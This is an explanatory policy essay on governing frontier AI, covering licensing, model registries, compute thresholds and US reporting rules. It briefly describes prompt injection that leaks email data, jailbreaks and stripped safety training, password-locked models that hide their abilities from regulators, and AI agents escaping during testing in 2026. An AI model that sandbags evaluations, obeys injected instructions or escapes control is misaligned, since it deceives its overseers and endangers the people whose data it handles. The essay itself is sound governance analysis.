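In May 2019, governments adopted their own AI principles through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Under these principles, AI systems should be fair, transparent, secure and safe throughout their lives, and the organisations behind them should manage risks and remain accountable. Forty-two countries signed up at first, and a month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. The OECD text also recommends that governments invest in AI research and help companies adopt the technology, so the signatories were promoting AI at least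 as much as restraining it.

An OECD recommendation is a political commitment rather than a treaty. A country that signs it should try to follow it, but no court can enforce it against that country, let alone against a company. The principles had an indirect effect, because the European Union later based the definition of AI in its AI Act closely on the OECD's. That gave legislators at least one answer to the problem of defining AI, which Scherer had left to his proposed agency.

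All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a longer recommendation in November 2021. Under it, governments should assess the ethical effects of AI systems, ensure that nobody uses AI for mass surveillance or "social scoring" (the official rating of citizens by their behaviour), and report on their progress. But states apply it "on a voluntary basis", and UNESCO has no inspectors to enter laboratories. The United States, home to almost half the projects on Fitzgerald and colleagues' list, left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023.

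Vague wording made the texts easier to adopt. Nearly every government can support fairness and safety, because each can decide for itself what the words require. An enforceable rule would have forced governments to agree on what they require, and in 2019 or 2021 few ministers saw an urgent reason to try. Some governments began to write binding rules in these years, but they acted separately. The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, China began to require companies to file details of certain algorithms in 2022, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

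## Licensing frontier AI, the proposals made from 2023 and the objections

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Legislators could now see for themselves that AI was advancing. The companies responsible were few and easy to name, unlike the scattered projects in Baum's survey. Within six months of the launch, OpenAI and others had asked US senators for a licensing law.

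### The Senate testimony and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country needed a licensing regime for large models and the computing power behind them. In remarks quoted by Anderljung and colleagues, he said he wanted to stop developers from freely sharing tools above a certain size and ability around the world, especially with America's competitors, and to require guarantees of security before deployment.

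Sam Altman followed in May, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed safety standards, independent audits, and an agency that would grant and revoke licences for any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. He gave no number for that scale, and in 2015 he had also left unspecified the "checkpoint" at which he wanted rules to begin. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier models, quotes written answers in which Altman compared such licences to those in other high-risk industries. Among the other witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review like the one for medicines, while Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

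The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation in September 2023. Under it, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of models and incidents. The framework was an outline rather than a bill, and it did not settle exactly which models would need a licence or what test results would justify a refusal. Congress never turned it into law.

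### Why Anderljung and colleagues wanted control before release

Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest early case for licensing in July 2023. The group of 24 included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and universities. They feared that frontier models could develop unexpected abilities, be misused and spread rapidly, but some of their evidence also counts against licensing.

A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as training compute grows, but particular abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved abruptly. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or result from how people measure the abilities. Users also discover abilities after release. For example, telling a language model to reason step by step improved its answers without retraining. A test on release day may therefore miss some of what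 a model can do.

Safeguards are unreliable too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. A model that manages someone's email might follow instructions hidden in a message and send private data to a stranger. Models can also spread quickly. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the files on public websites. Training a frontier model costs far more than running it, so many more people can misuse one than can build one.

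The LLaMA leak is good evidence for acting before release. The unpredictability of new abilities complicates the case for licensing, because if developers cannot foresee what a model will do, the officials deciding whether to permit its training probably cannot either.

### A licence to deploy and a licence to develop

Under a licence to deploy, a company could train a frontier model freely but could not release it widely until it had met safety standards. Regulators treat medicines roughly this way. Under a licence to develop, the company would need permission for the training itself.

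Anderljung and colleagues gave reasons why a deployment licence might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Companies let contractors test unreleased models and let their own staff use them, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also never release a model and sell only the inventions it produces. AI agents escaped during testing in 2026, which supports the argument that a deployment licence might not be enough.

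Control at the development stage has precedents. The United States requires a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspections. A licence to develop AI might require protection against theft, a record of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They did not want to license the models of 2023, and they worried that premature rules would burden safety research as well. They were therefore more cautious about licensing than Altman, although critics often treated the two positions as the same.

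### One developer's application under *Certified Safe*

The American system for approving medicines grew out of two disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law required evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to object to a new drug. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness. It also ended the rule that a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not object in time, so companies now have to wait for the FDA's approval.

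Salvador based his scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs. Suppose a company called Acme plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It first talks informally with the regulator, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, and reports its planned compute. A project below 10^26 FLOP would normally need no further review, though officials could choose to review a smaller model with an unusual design. Acme's project is well above that threshold, so a board of independent experts and senior officials takes over the case and can approve or reject Acme's documents at every later stage.

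Before training, Acme applies for a training authorisation. It must file

- a full description of the model, its training data and the way customers will use it
- a timetable of how much compute each phase of training will take
- predictions, with margins of error, of the model's performance at set points during training
- the safety measures it will use while training
- the data centres where it will train and store the model, with evidence that they are secure enough.

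The board examines Acme's predictions most closely. Acme risks a forced pause later if it predicts too little ability, and has to pay for unnecessary security if it predicts too much. If the board cannot verify the reasoning behind the predictions, it is likely to refuse permission, and Acme then cannot start the run.

Training takes several months, during which Acme regularly tests saved copies of the model. If the results are somewhat better than predicted, Acme must revise its forecast and perhaps tighten security. If the model already equals the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving, the board may order Acme to stop.

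Meanwhile the regulator and Acme write two documents. The certification basis, mostly the regulator's work, lists the requirements the model must meet. Acme's certification plan describes an experiment for each requirement. Aviation requirements can be very exact. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador does not attempt a full list for AI, but suggests that a public chatbot might have to keep its rate of harmful answers low on a standard test for bias.

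After training, Acme runs the experiments and gives the regulator full access to the model. Officials repeat a sample of the tests without telling Acme in advance which ones. If Acme cannot demonstrate an item, the board can ask for more evidence or find that the model does not comply. Acme can then change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for approval of a narrower use, such as use by its own trusted staff. Otherwise Acme is not allowed to deploy the model, despite its expense.

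If the board is satisfied, it issues a certificate listing the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. Acme must keep testing the model, report incidents and admit inspectors. The regulator can fine Acme or suspend or revoke the certificate. Revocation works only while Acme alone has the model's parameters.

Salvador's main evidence for this approach is the FAA's record. He counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, after he wrote, though aircraft certification was not at fault. More seriously, his figure excludes accidents abroad. The FAA had certified Boeing's 737 MAX before two crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Boeing later agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. The record is still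 very good, but it suggests that approval is weakest when the regulator relies on the applicant for its facts, and an AI regulator would have to rely on applicants even more.

### Carpenter's conditions and the problem of tests

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether approval could work for frontier AI. They identified several features that make it work elsewhere: officials can define the product and estimate its risks by experiment, its harms do not spread far beyond the people who use it, and one company is clearly responsible for it. Pills fit this description fairly well, but frontier models fit it badly because developers keep changing them, other companies build them into their own products, and a stolen copy can harm people who never used it.

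Frontier AI does meet another of Carpenter's conditions. A drug company needs approval for a steady stream of new products, so it has a strong reason not to deceive the agency today. AI developers bring out a new generation of models every year or two and would have a similar reason to be honest with a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, but thought governments could first learn from milder rules and better tests.

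Measuring risk is probably the hardest condition to meet. The FDA can count heart problems among thousands of patients, but nobody can run thousands of trials of a catastrophe. The FAA's rules for commercial space launches cap the expected number of casualties at 0.0001 for certain hazards, but no reliable method exists for calculating such a figure for a frontier model. Salvador considers writing a complete list of requirements perhaps the most threatening obstacle to his own scheme.

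Even fairly good tests cause trouble when there are many of them. Suppose that a certification basis has 20 items, that each test correctly passes a safe model 95 per cent of the time, and that the errors are independent. The probability that a completely safe model passes everything is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

At 99 per cent accuracy it rises to 0.82. The regulator could allow retests, but then a dangerous model would also have more chances to pass by luck.

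Neel Guha and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, made a broader objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend, but they applied the word to laws. A licensing agency must write criteria for granting and revoking licences, often in advance. Guha and colleagues doubted that governments had the technical methods or staff to do this, and warned that a law's aims can conflict once they become specific.

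Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept that regulators know too little to write detailed rules. They propose starting with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while regulators and outside bodies closely watch how companies apply them. Governments would urgently hire experts, and more specific rules would follow. The plan assumes that officials are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them. That is plausible for supervision, where an inspector can ask a company to do more. The plan is weaker for licensing, because an official who refuses a licence under a vague principle may have to explain to a court why the company's evidence was not good enough.

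### Incumbents, open weights and concentrated power

Altman's request for a licence made many people suspicious, because an established company can afford lawyers and testing teams and may welcome a law that slows its competitors. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can increase the power of incumbents and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations. Salvador considers the burden on small companies minor. A high threshold spares most of them, since renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million at the October 2026 transaction price. Well-funded challengers just behind the leaders have the most to lose, because a few months' delay could matter much more to them than the cost of an application.

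Salvador's scheme would be harder for open-weight developers to satisfy, because it requires a company to test its model with the methods that users will have. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and researchers have removed the safety training from published models this way. An open-weight model would therefore have to be safe without its safeguards, and a very capable model might never be.

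Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models. They would still hold back models with potentially dangerous abilities until developers could show that release was safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. The comparison is imperfect because a manufacturer can often repair a flaw within months, while nobody can say when a model that can explain how to make a weapon would become safe to publish.

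Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, thought licensing might do more harm than the dangers it was meant to prevent. He had commented on the draft by Anderljung and colleagues, and he replied to it in July 2023 in the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, just as no computer manufacturer can guarantee that nobody will misuse its products. A law that demanded such a guarantee would, he argued, effectively end public release. Large companies would keep full use of the most powerful models, and if those models were as powerful as the advocates of licensing feared, he expected the companies to gain enormous power over everyone else. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and keep access to the technology broad.

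Much of this dispute depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access. In computer security, defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and fix their own weaknesses. With an engineered disease, one attacker might do damage that millions of well-meaning users could not undo. Howard's argument is also stronger against a licence that controls only release than against one that also covers internal use. High training costs have already concentrated frontier development in a few companies, and the broader licence would give the public some authority over what they do with unreleased models.

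### Whether a government could enforce a licence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. As training became cheaper, more groups could build capable models without permission, so the law would mainly restrain companies willing to obey it. Licensing would also reduce the number of suppliers, leaving many products with the same weaknesses. They preferred strengthening the defences of likely targets.

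Salvador considers illegal training a fairly easy problem because it needs a large data centre, and few exist. He relied partly on the duty to report computing clusters under the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The reporting threshold was also high, at 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips at their peak of about 10^15 operations a second each. With half that many chips, at the utilisation Meta achieved, a company could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months without having to report the cluster. The order also required it to report the run itself, but officials would have needed other evidence, such as chip sales or electricity use, to catch a company that lied.

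Illegal use is harder to detect. A developer could secretly copy a model for its engineers before approval, or obtain a certificate for one model and then offer customers another. Researchers have built models that act less capable than they are until someone enters a password. A company could use this technique to deceive a regulator, much as Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators got a full explanation in 2015, after a Volkswagen employee defied instructions and told them. Salvador therefore recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, and he considers unauthorised deployment one of the most serious problems for his scheme.

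Falling costs create a longer-term difficulty. Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

in three years, and at an unchanged rental price its cost would fall from $190 million to about $7 million. The factor of three is only an assumption, but the improvement is real. By late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, was scoring higher on a common knowledge test than Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A regulator could keep lowering its threshold, but it would then have many more applications to examine.

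Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right that licensing cannot contain an ability forever. It might still confine the ability to a few supervised companies for several years, which could be valuable if people used the time to prepare.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

The American constitution protects freedom of speech, and computer code can count as speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines which controls would survive in court. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.

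Their main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project in the 1990s. The government required a licence to export it, and Bernstein argued that this stopped him from teaching or publishing his own work. The courts sided with him because people used the program's readable source code to exchange ideas. An appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version meant only for machines. The case is not binding, and the law is still unsettled.

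Mark and Scher compare a model's parameters to object code, since people don't use billions of numbers to discuss ideas. They conclude that the Constitution probably does not protect the parameters but does protect the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. Even if courts disagreed about the parameters, they would probably allow a licensing system with adequate procedures.

Classifying AI research, or making it a legal secret, would be much harder to defend. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts sensitive nuclear research. Courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be difficult to show for a paper describing a more efficient training method, even if thousands of such papers together made dangerous models cheap to build.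 A licensing law could therefore control the models while the knowledge needed to reproduce them continued to spread.

Congress would also have to act. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance, so a president could not easily create a licensing system alone. Mark and Scher add that an agency's normal rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. Other countries have different constitutions and could still license developers on their own territory.

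### Private regulators as an alternative

Some people who thought government too slow or too ignorant to license developers proposed that it license private regulators instead. Gillian Hadfield, who wrote the 2023 paper with 23 others, and Jack Clark of Anthropic called this arrangement a regulatory market. The government would set the results it wanted, private regulators would compete to find ways of achieving them, and developers would have to buy services from one of them.

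Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify frontier developers. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, also offered legal protection in return for private certification, but it did not pass that year.

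Private bodies could pay higher salaries than a ministry and change their standards faster, but they would depend on fees from the companies they judged. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the financial crisis of 2008, when they gave high grades to bad mortgage securities. The remedy is for the government to withdraw authority from a lenient body, but officials would need much the same expertise to recognise leniency that critics say they lack. Under Ball's scheme, a developer that did not want legal protection could also stay outside and train whatever it liked.

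### Licensing in December 2026

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require a licence to train a frontier model. The European and Californian rules require developers to supply information but not to wait for permission. China comes closer to a licence to deploy, because officials review chatbots before companies may offer them to the public, but that review does not cover models that a company trains and keeps to itself. The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, would license auditors rather than developers. Other reformers have settled for a register, which is a weaker step.

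## Registering AI models and training runs, proposals from 2023

A registry requires less of a government than licensing does, because officials need not decide whether a model is safe. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that every country should start with a registry. Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a former California Supreme Court justice, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company.

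Governments already register companies and stockbrokers. In 2023, supporters of registering AI models and training runs argued that each AI company knew what it was building but could only guess about its competitors, while governments knew only what the companies chose to tell them. Governments therefore could not inspect projects they did not know about. If a model began to damage hospital computers, officials might lose hours finding out which company ran it and who there could switch it off.

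Under the proposal, developers of models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities, but would not hand over the model itself. In the United States, an office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register, perhaps without a new law at first.

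Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, and a developer that deceived the office could lose its registration. This would be much like losing a licence, except that the grounds would be dishonesty rather than danger. Hadfield and colleagues expected well-meaning companies to comply, which would let the police concentrate on the others, though they might not be able to find them.

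### What outsiders can count without a register

The research institute Epoch AI keeps an unofficial list of large models. Its staff reviewed releases from companies with enough chips for large training runs, then searched test rankings and popular downloads for other models with similar performance. Their count through mid-2025 includes 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that may have been.

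Only two models on that list are above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but calls the second figure speculative. The list does not include GPT-5 or any model from 2026. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Many developers publish too little for anyone to apply the compute formula. In those cases Epoch often estimates compute from test scores. When its researchers tried this on models with known compute, they were wrong by an average factor of 2.2. They estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model whose true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have put it above the European threshold when it was actually below. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch included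 them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

The list also leaves out any model that a company keeps secret. A legal duty to register would replace Epoch's estimates with the developers' own figures, but it would reveal secret models only if it applied before release.

### What a developer would have to file

Hadfield later joined McKernon and colleagues, whose 2024 report turned the idea into a detailed design. As an example, they suggest that a model should qualify if it meets any one of four conditions:

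- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 active parameters
- at least 10^23 FLOP, together with either training mainly on data from a high-risk field or a demonstrated ability to make dangerous work in that field easier.

The high-risk fields are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI that can copy or improve itself. An entry for a model from Acme, the imaginary company that applied for a licence under *Certified Safe*, might look like this:

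| Field | Acme's entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | Acme AI Inc., with its company number, address and emergency telephone number |
| Model | Acme-5, version 1, for release on 1 March 2027 |
| Openness | Closed: customers cannot download the parameters, data or code |
| Size | 8 trillion parameters, of which 800 billion are active |
| Training compute | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, including 2 × 10^25 after the main run |
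| Training data | 62.5 trillion tokens of text, images and audio |
| Architecture | Transformer with a mixture of experts, 120 layers |
| Hardware | Acme's own cluster, with a peak of 10^20 operations a second |
| Security | Summary of how Acme protects the parameters, training data and source code |
| Tests | Methods and results of Acme's tests, including attempts to bypass its safeguards |
| Uses | Writing and programming; can also find flaws in software |
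| Monitoring | What Acme checks after release, and what would lead it to alert the government |

After an accident, an official could use this entry to call the right company and would know that Acme could cut off every customer at once. The entry does not give the location of Acme's data centres, because McKernon and colleagues thought that information would help saboteurs more than regulators. Acme would have to report any tests it chose to run, but would not have to run any particular ones.

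Acme would register its model before giving the public access. McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration, but thought the information would be less reliable and companies would have to report many experiments they never released. They accepted that a model can cause harm during testing, and wanted governments to eventually get information about models still in development. The escapes of 2026 happened during testing, so the lack of registration before that stage now looks like the most serious gap in the design.

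Acme would confirm or correct its entry twice a year. It would have to file a full entry for a new version that exceeded the best earlier one by about 20 per cent in size, compute or data, but could report other versions by name alone. Approved officials could read the whole register, while the public could check only whether a model was on it.

Customers' duty to avoid unregistered models would mostly affect businesses. A phone manufacturer, for example, could demand proof of registration in its contract with the developer. McKernon and colleagues saw little point in prosecuting everyone who used an unregistered chatbot.

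### Three models and two thresholds

The compute threshold would probably determine most of the entries on such a register. Whether it would cover the models that matter depends on how developers make them.

Acme's model is the easy case. The main run alone takes

6 × (8 × 10^11) × (6.25 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is well above both common thresholds.

The second case is a smaller model that its developer improves through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software reinforces whatever led to good answers. Suppose the model has 100 billion active parameters and its main run uses 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning then uses the same amount of computation again, bringing the total to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, still below 10^26. The model crosses the European threshold only if regulators count the reinforcement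 learning, and Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that they leave it out.

In the third case, a company trains a "student" model partly on the outputs of Acme's model, a method called distillation. The student has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, one trillion of which Acme's model wrote. Training takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Producing text costs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the teacher's share of the work adds

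2 × (8 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 7.9 × 10^24, still below both thresholds. The law firm Fenwick says in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the student might be nearly as capable as its teacher. Fenwick adds that the AI Act also lets officials rely on other evidence, such as test scores.

| Model | Total compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
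|---|---|---|---|
| Very large first run | 3.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller model with heavy reinforcement learning | 1.8 × 10^25 | Only if the second stage counts | No |
| Student of a larger model | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No |

The last two cases are realistic. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by further training an earlier model, V3. V3's main training run used roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, yet R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers.

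McKernon and colleagues' fourth condition could bring such models onto the register, because it applies from 10^23 FLOP. But a model not trained mainly on data from a high-risk field meets the condition only if somebody has demonstrated that it has a dangerous ability. Since the register requires no tests, a developer could keep the model off it by not testing for dangerous abilities.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

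Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other figure. She also thought researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at a given scale. Harms such as toxic text and leaks of private data already occurred in models far below the thresholds.

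One of her examples was Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. Llama-3 8B had about 4 per cent of Falcon's parameters, but the gap in compute was smaller because it trained on 15 trillion tokens against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. It still used only about a fifth of Falcon's compute (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP against 3.8 × 10^24), although the two models were released within a year of each other.

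Later evidence mostly supports Hooker. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, its predecessor from that February, because further training after the main run gave better returns. Epoch's mid-2025 figure for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-5 below 10^26. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so the growth of training runs may only have paused. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4's main training run used more data than any earlier model's, but that evaluators did not find the model markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

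Final training runs also make up less than half of developers' spending on computing for research and development, according to a March 2026 analysis by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. They used evidence that emerged after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public. A register that records only the compute used to train each model would therefore miss most of this spending.

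Users and other companies can also add abilities after training, for example with software that asks a model for many answers and keeps the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that training thresholds do not capture these gains, and that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training. Twice-yearly updates would help when the original developer makes the changes, but much less with an open-weight model, which strangers can alter without telling anyone.

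Defenders of thresholds answer that officials need them only to decide where to look first. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That article dates from the GPT-4 period, however, and GPT-5 makes the claim harder to defend. Heim and Koessler want research on combining compute with other measures, such as the number of users. They see high promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of compute for better algorithms.

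The compute threshold is hard to update because better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight or nine months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

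Hooker recommended a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, together with an index of several risk measures. The moving threshold would keep the workload manageable, but a model as dangerous as last year's leader could drop off the register because others had overtaken it. Keeping it registered would then depend on the index, which again requires good tests.

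Another option is for frontier AI laws to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. This would deal with the second case above if the developer were large, however it divided its compute between stages, and Denain and Wu's finding strengthens the argument for it. It would not cover a small company that distilled a powerful model. A register could reasonably list both companies and models.

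### Secrets, costs and the next step

A register would put sensitive information about every leading developer in one place. Spies who gained access could learn which models had dangerous abilities and how each company protected them. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that governments have failed to protect such data before. In 2015, attackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office. The researchers propose collecting less information. Companies would describe a model's architecture too generally for anyone to copy it, give broad categories of training data instead of sources, and leave out the addresses of data centres. This would limit the damage from a leak, but it would also make it harder for officials to check what a company told them.

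A high threshold would exempt small developers from registration, as it would from licensing, but if regulators lowered it as algorithms improved, much smaller companies would have to register. Extra duties would also increase the burden on companies. In a hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, a Canadian MP described a federal register that would require companies to assess risks and submit a plan for reducing them, and understood the witness to think it was too complex. The register proposed by McKernon and colleagues would not require a risk assessment or a plan.

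Some opponents may see a register as the first step towards licensing, with some reason. Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" for policymakers who later want licences. McKernon and colleagues deny that their scheme is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licences, mandatory off switches and restrictions on access among the measures it could make possible. The register would give officials none of those powers, and legislators would have to vote for each one separately. They might use the register's information to decide that licensing was unnecessary.

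## American reporting rules and state laws, 2023–2026

The US government started collecting information about large training runs in January 2024 but stopped a year later, before regular reporting had begun. California, New York and Illinois then passed laws that require large developers to publish their safety practices, but state officials learn much less from these laws about what the companies are training.

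### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyber-attacks and evading human control.

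Until Commerce set its own threshold, the order also required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold covered much smaller organisations. At the October 2026 transaction price for H100 chips, 10^23 operations cost about $190,000, which a university laboratory could afford. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, reported using about 10^24 operations to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024.

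A company had to report its current and planned training, how it protected that work against attack, who held the model's parameters, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. These duties applied whether or not the company intended to sell or release the model, so they covered research as well as products.

Anyone who owned a computing cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power. Officials could have used these reports to compare a company's declared training runs with the machines it owned.

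The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would have to identify any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyber-attacks. This part of the order relied on the president's emergency powers over international commerce.

### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

Congress had never passed a law on AI reporting, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, to require the domestic reports. Section 705 lets the president demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and inspect a company's records and premises, to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. Congress has since widened the act's definition of "national defence" to include energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure.

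In the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department argued that makers of military equipment and security software would come to depend on frontier models. It said the government therefore needed to know who was building these models, whether they were reliable and how well their developers protected them from theft.

Critics considered this a misuse of an emergency law. Bullock (2024) examined their case in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*. Earlier administrations had mostly used section 705 for one-off industry surveys, including one of AI in 1994, while the new reporting would continue indefinitely. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected to using the act outside emergencies for purposes with no direct link to defence production. Bullock thought this might be a reasonable objection to the policy but a weak legal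 argument, because nothing in the act limits surveys to a single occasion. Presidents of both parties had also used the act for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. His reading of the statute seems sound, but no court ruled on it.

### The proposed quarterly reports

On 26 January 2024 Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a rule that would have turned the survey into a permanent system run by its Bureau of Industry and Security.

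Suppose Acme, the imaginary developer, had planned to start a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 September 2025. It would have had to email the bureau by 15 April, when notice was due for everything planned until 15 October. The bureau would have replied with questions, and Acme would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. Acme would have had to report again every quarter. Once it had no more large runs or clusters to declare, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The bureau would have kept the answers confidential. It could have asked about almost any safety or security matter, but it would have had no power under the rule to delay the run.

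This would have given officials more warning than the register McKernon and colleagues designed, which a developer joins only before release. It would also have recorded runs that failed or produced a model for internal use only. Commerce also dropped the condition that all the machines in a cluster be in one data centre, which would have made it harder for a company to avoid reporting by spreading its chips over several connected sites.

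The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

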